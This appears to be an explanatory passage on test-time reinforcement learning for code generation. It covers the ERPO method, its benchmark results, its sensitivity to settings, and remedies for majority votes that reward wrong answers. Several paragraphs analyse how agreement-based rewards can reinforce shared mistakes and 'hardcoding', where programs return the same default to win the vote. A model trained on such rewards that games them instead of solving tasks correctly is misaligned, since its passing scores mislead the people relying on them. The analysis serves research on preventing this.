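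Xu, Chen and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, ERPO, in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (September 2026). It works without official inputs.

1. The model writes ten test inputs per problem, one at a time, and has to make each one different in structure from those before it. It does not predict outputs. The system adds the inputs of any examples in the description.
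2. The model writes 16 programs, and the system runs them all on these inputs.
3. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. A crash earns nothing.
4. The system scales the scores by the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the example above, and then sets the values of the top half to zero. What remains is mostly negative, so training mainly discourages programs that disagree with the others.
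5. A further penalty applies if the model's choices of text become too random. With *H* for the entropy, which measures this randomness, the penalty is 0.5 × max(0, *H* − 0.5)².

Xu and colleagues ignore the top half because high scores are poor proof of correctness. Of Qwen3-4B's programs that always gave the most common output, 44% failed the hidden tests, compared with 92% of those that scored 0.5 or less. Part of this contrast comes from the difficulty of the problems, since about 74% of the untrained model's programs fail overall. Relative to that rate, a perfect score multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 3.6, and a low score divides them by about 4. High and low scores are therefore similarly strong evidence, but when most programs are wrong, a penalty for a low score is much more likely to be correct than a reward for a perfect one.

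The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on LiveCodeBench's problem descriptions. The last two columns show averages over three other collections not used in training.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench: first attempt right | LiveCodeBench: at least one of 16 right | Others: first attempt right | Others: at least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 13.8% | 25.7% |
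| Public tests with correct outputs | 33.8% | 35.4% | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| Agreement score used directly | 27.8% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 22.1% |
| Penalties for scores below 0.5 | 25.7% | 39.4% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 25.4% | 39.3% |

ERPO beat even the public tests. Its LiveCodeBench score varied by only about 0.3 points across three runs. It also increased the range of problems the model could solve, raising the share with at least one correct program in 256 attempts from 40.1% to 51.9%. Using CodeT to choose among up to 32 programs from the untrained model never scored above 29.1%.

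The method is not very sensitive to its settings. Ignoring the top 25%, 50% or 75% of programs gave first-attempt scores between 36.4% and 36.9%, but ignoring only the top 10% gave 29.8%. Using five, ten and twenty generated inputs gave 35.8%, 36.7% and 36.5%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, entropy ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 all helped, but training was slow at 0.2, and at 1.0 the gains peaked and then faded. Controlling entropy seems necessary, because the version that penalised low scores without a ceiling became more and more random until it collapsed.

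More inputs do not always expose a mistake. One task was to add 1 + *N* + *N*² up to *N*ᴹ and print "inf" if the sum exceeded a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs, including *N* = 2 with *M* = 20 and with *M* = 30. But for *N* = 2 with *M* = 29, two of them printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf".

ERPO would not reverse the push towards the mistake in the original example either, though it would weaken it. If the two behaviours differ on every input, the five wrong programs score 1 and the three right ones score 0, so four of the wrong programs fill the top half. The fifth keeps its +0.77, and the right programs still get −1.29 each.

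### Remedies for a wrong majority

Adding programs from another model can reverse the result if that model makes different mistakes. Suppose it contributes eight programs, three of them right and five each wrong in a new way. The right behaviour then wins by six votes to five. If the second model instead makes the same mistake as often as the first, the wrong behaviour wins by ten votes to six. The study of 224 problems found that mixing models helps but leaves much of the correlation in place.

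The result also depends on how the system counts the votes. RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, gives more weight to models whose own answers agree more often. Here the first model would get a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 3, the sizes of their largest groups. The wrong behaviour would win by 25 (5 × 5) to 24 (5 × 3 + 3 × 3), because the first model is more consistent in its mistake.

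Rephrasing the question is an easier way to get different votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this kept votes accurate in experiments where ordinary majority voting declined sharply. In the version that He and colleagues describe, an answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original question and another for matching the majority on the rephrased one. If rephrasing removes the misreading, the right and wrong programs earn one point each, so the update is zero and training at least stops reinforcing the error. Rephrasing would not reduce hardcoding if the new question came with the same examples.

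*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with a tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. This is more promising for mathematics than for programs, because running a program shows what it prints, which the vote is already based on, but not what it should print.

An older, frozen copy of the model can supply the votes instead. In the example, it would also vote five to three for the wrong behaviour, and would keep doing so even if training on other tasks had since put the right programs ahead in the current model's votes. But its votes cannot drift towards a single answer for everything. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen votes kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes from the current model. However, Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, votes from the untrained model were right almost as often as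 fresh votes but delivered only 63% of the correct update, while fresh votes delivered 98%.

Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse over three passes through the data by training only on the one-third of problems with the most one-sided votes. This needs no labels, but it would be a bad defence against shared hardcoding, because if all the programs return the same default, the vote is unanimous and the problem looks easy.

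Lin and colleagues' system reduces or skips updates on problems whose majority answer changes often and then settles. It also gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include the three right programs. The system cut the share of problems that Llama got worse at from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised its average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2%. But because the system uses only votes, it would treat a five-to-three lead for the right programs the same way and slow useful learning too.

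Early stopping requires some trusted answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so early stopping worked well against a general collapse. It would not prevent a collapse on the task in the example, where accuracy could fall from 37.5% to almost zero while the average across tasks was still rising.

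Trusted tests for a few tasks can also supply correct rewards, but a few may not be enough. Suppose that on every task in a batch, programs with the same hardcoding outnumber the others five to three, and that one task in ten has trusted tests with fresh inputs. Each task with trusted tests pushes the model away from hardcoding as strongly as each of the others pushes it towards hardcoding. The net push towards hardcoding is still 80% of what it would be without the trusted tests, and the tasks that have them would each need more than nine times the weight of the others to reverse it. These few tasks would be far more useful for detecting hardcoding, because hardcoded programs would fail the trusted tests while agreement on all the other tasks kept rising.
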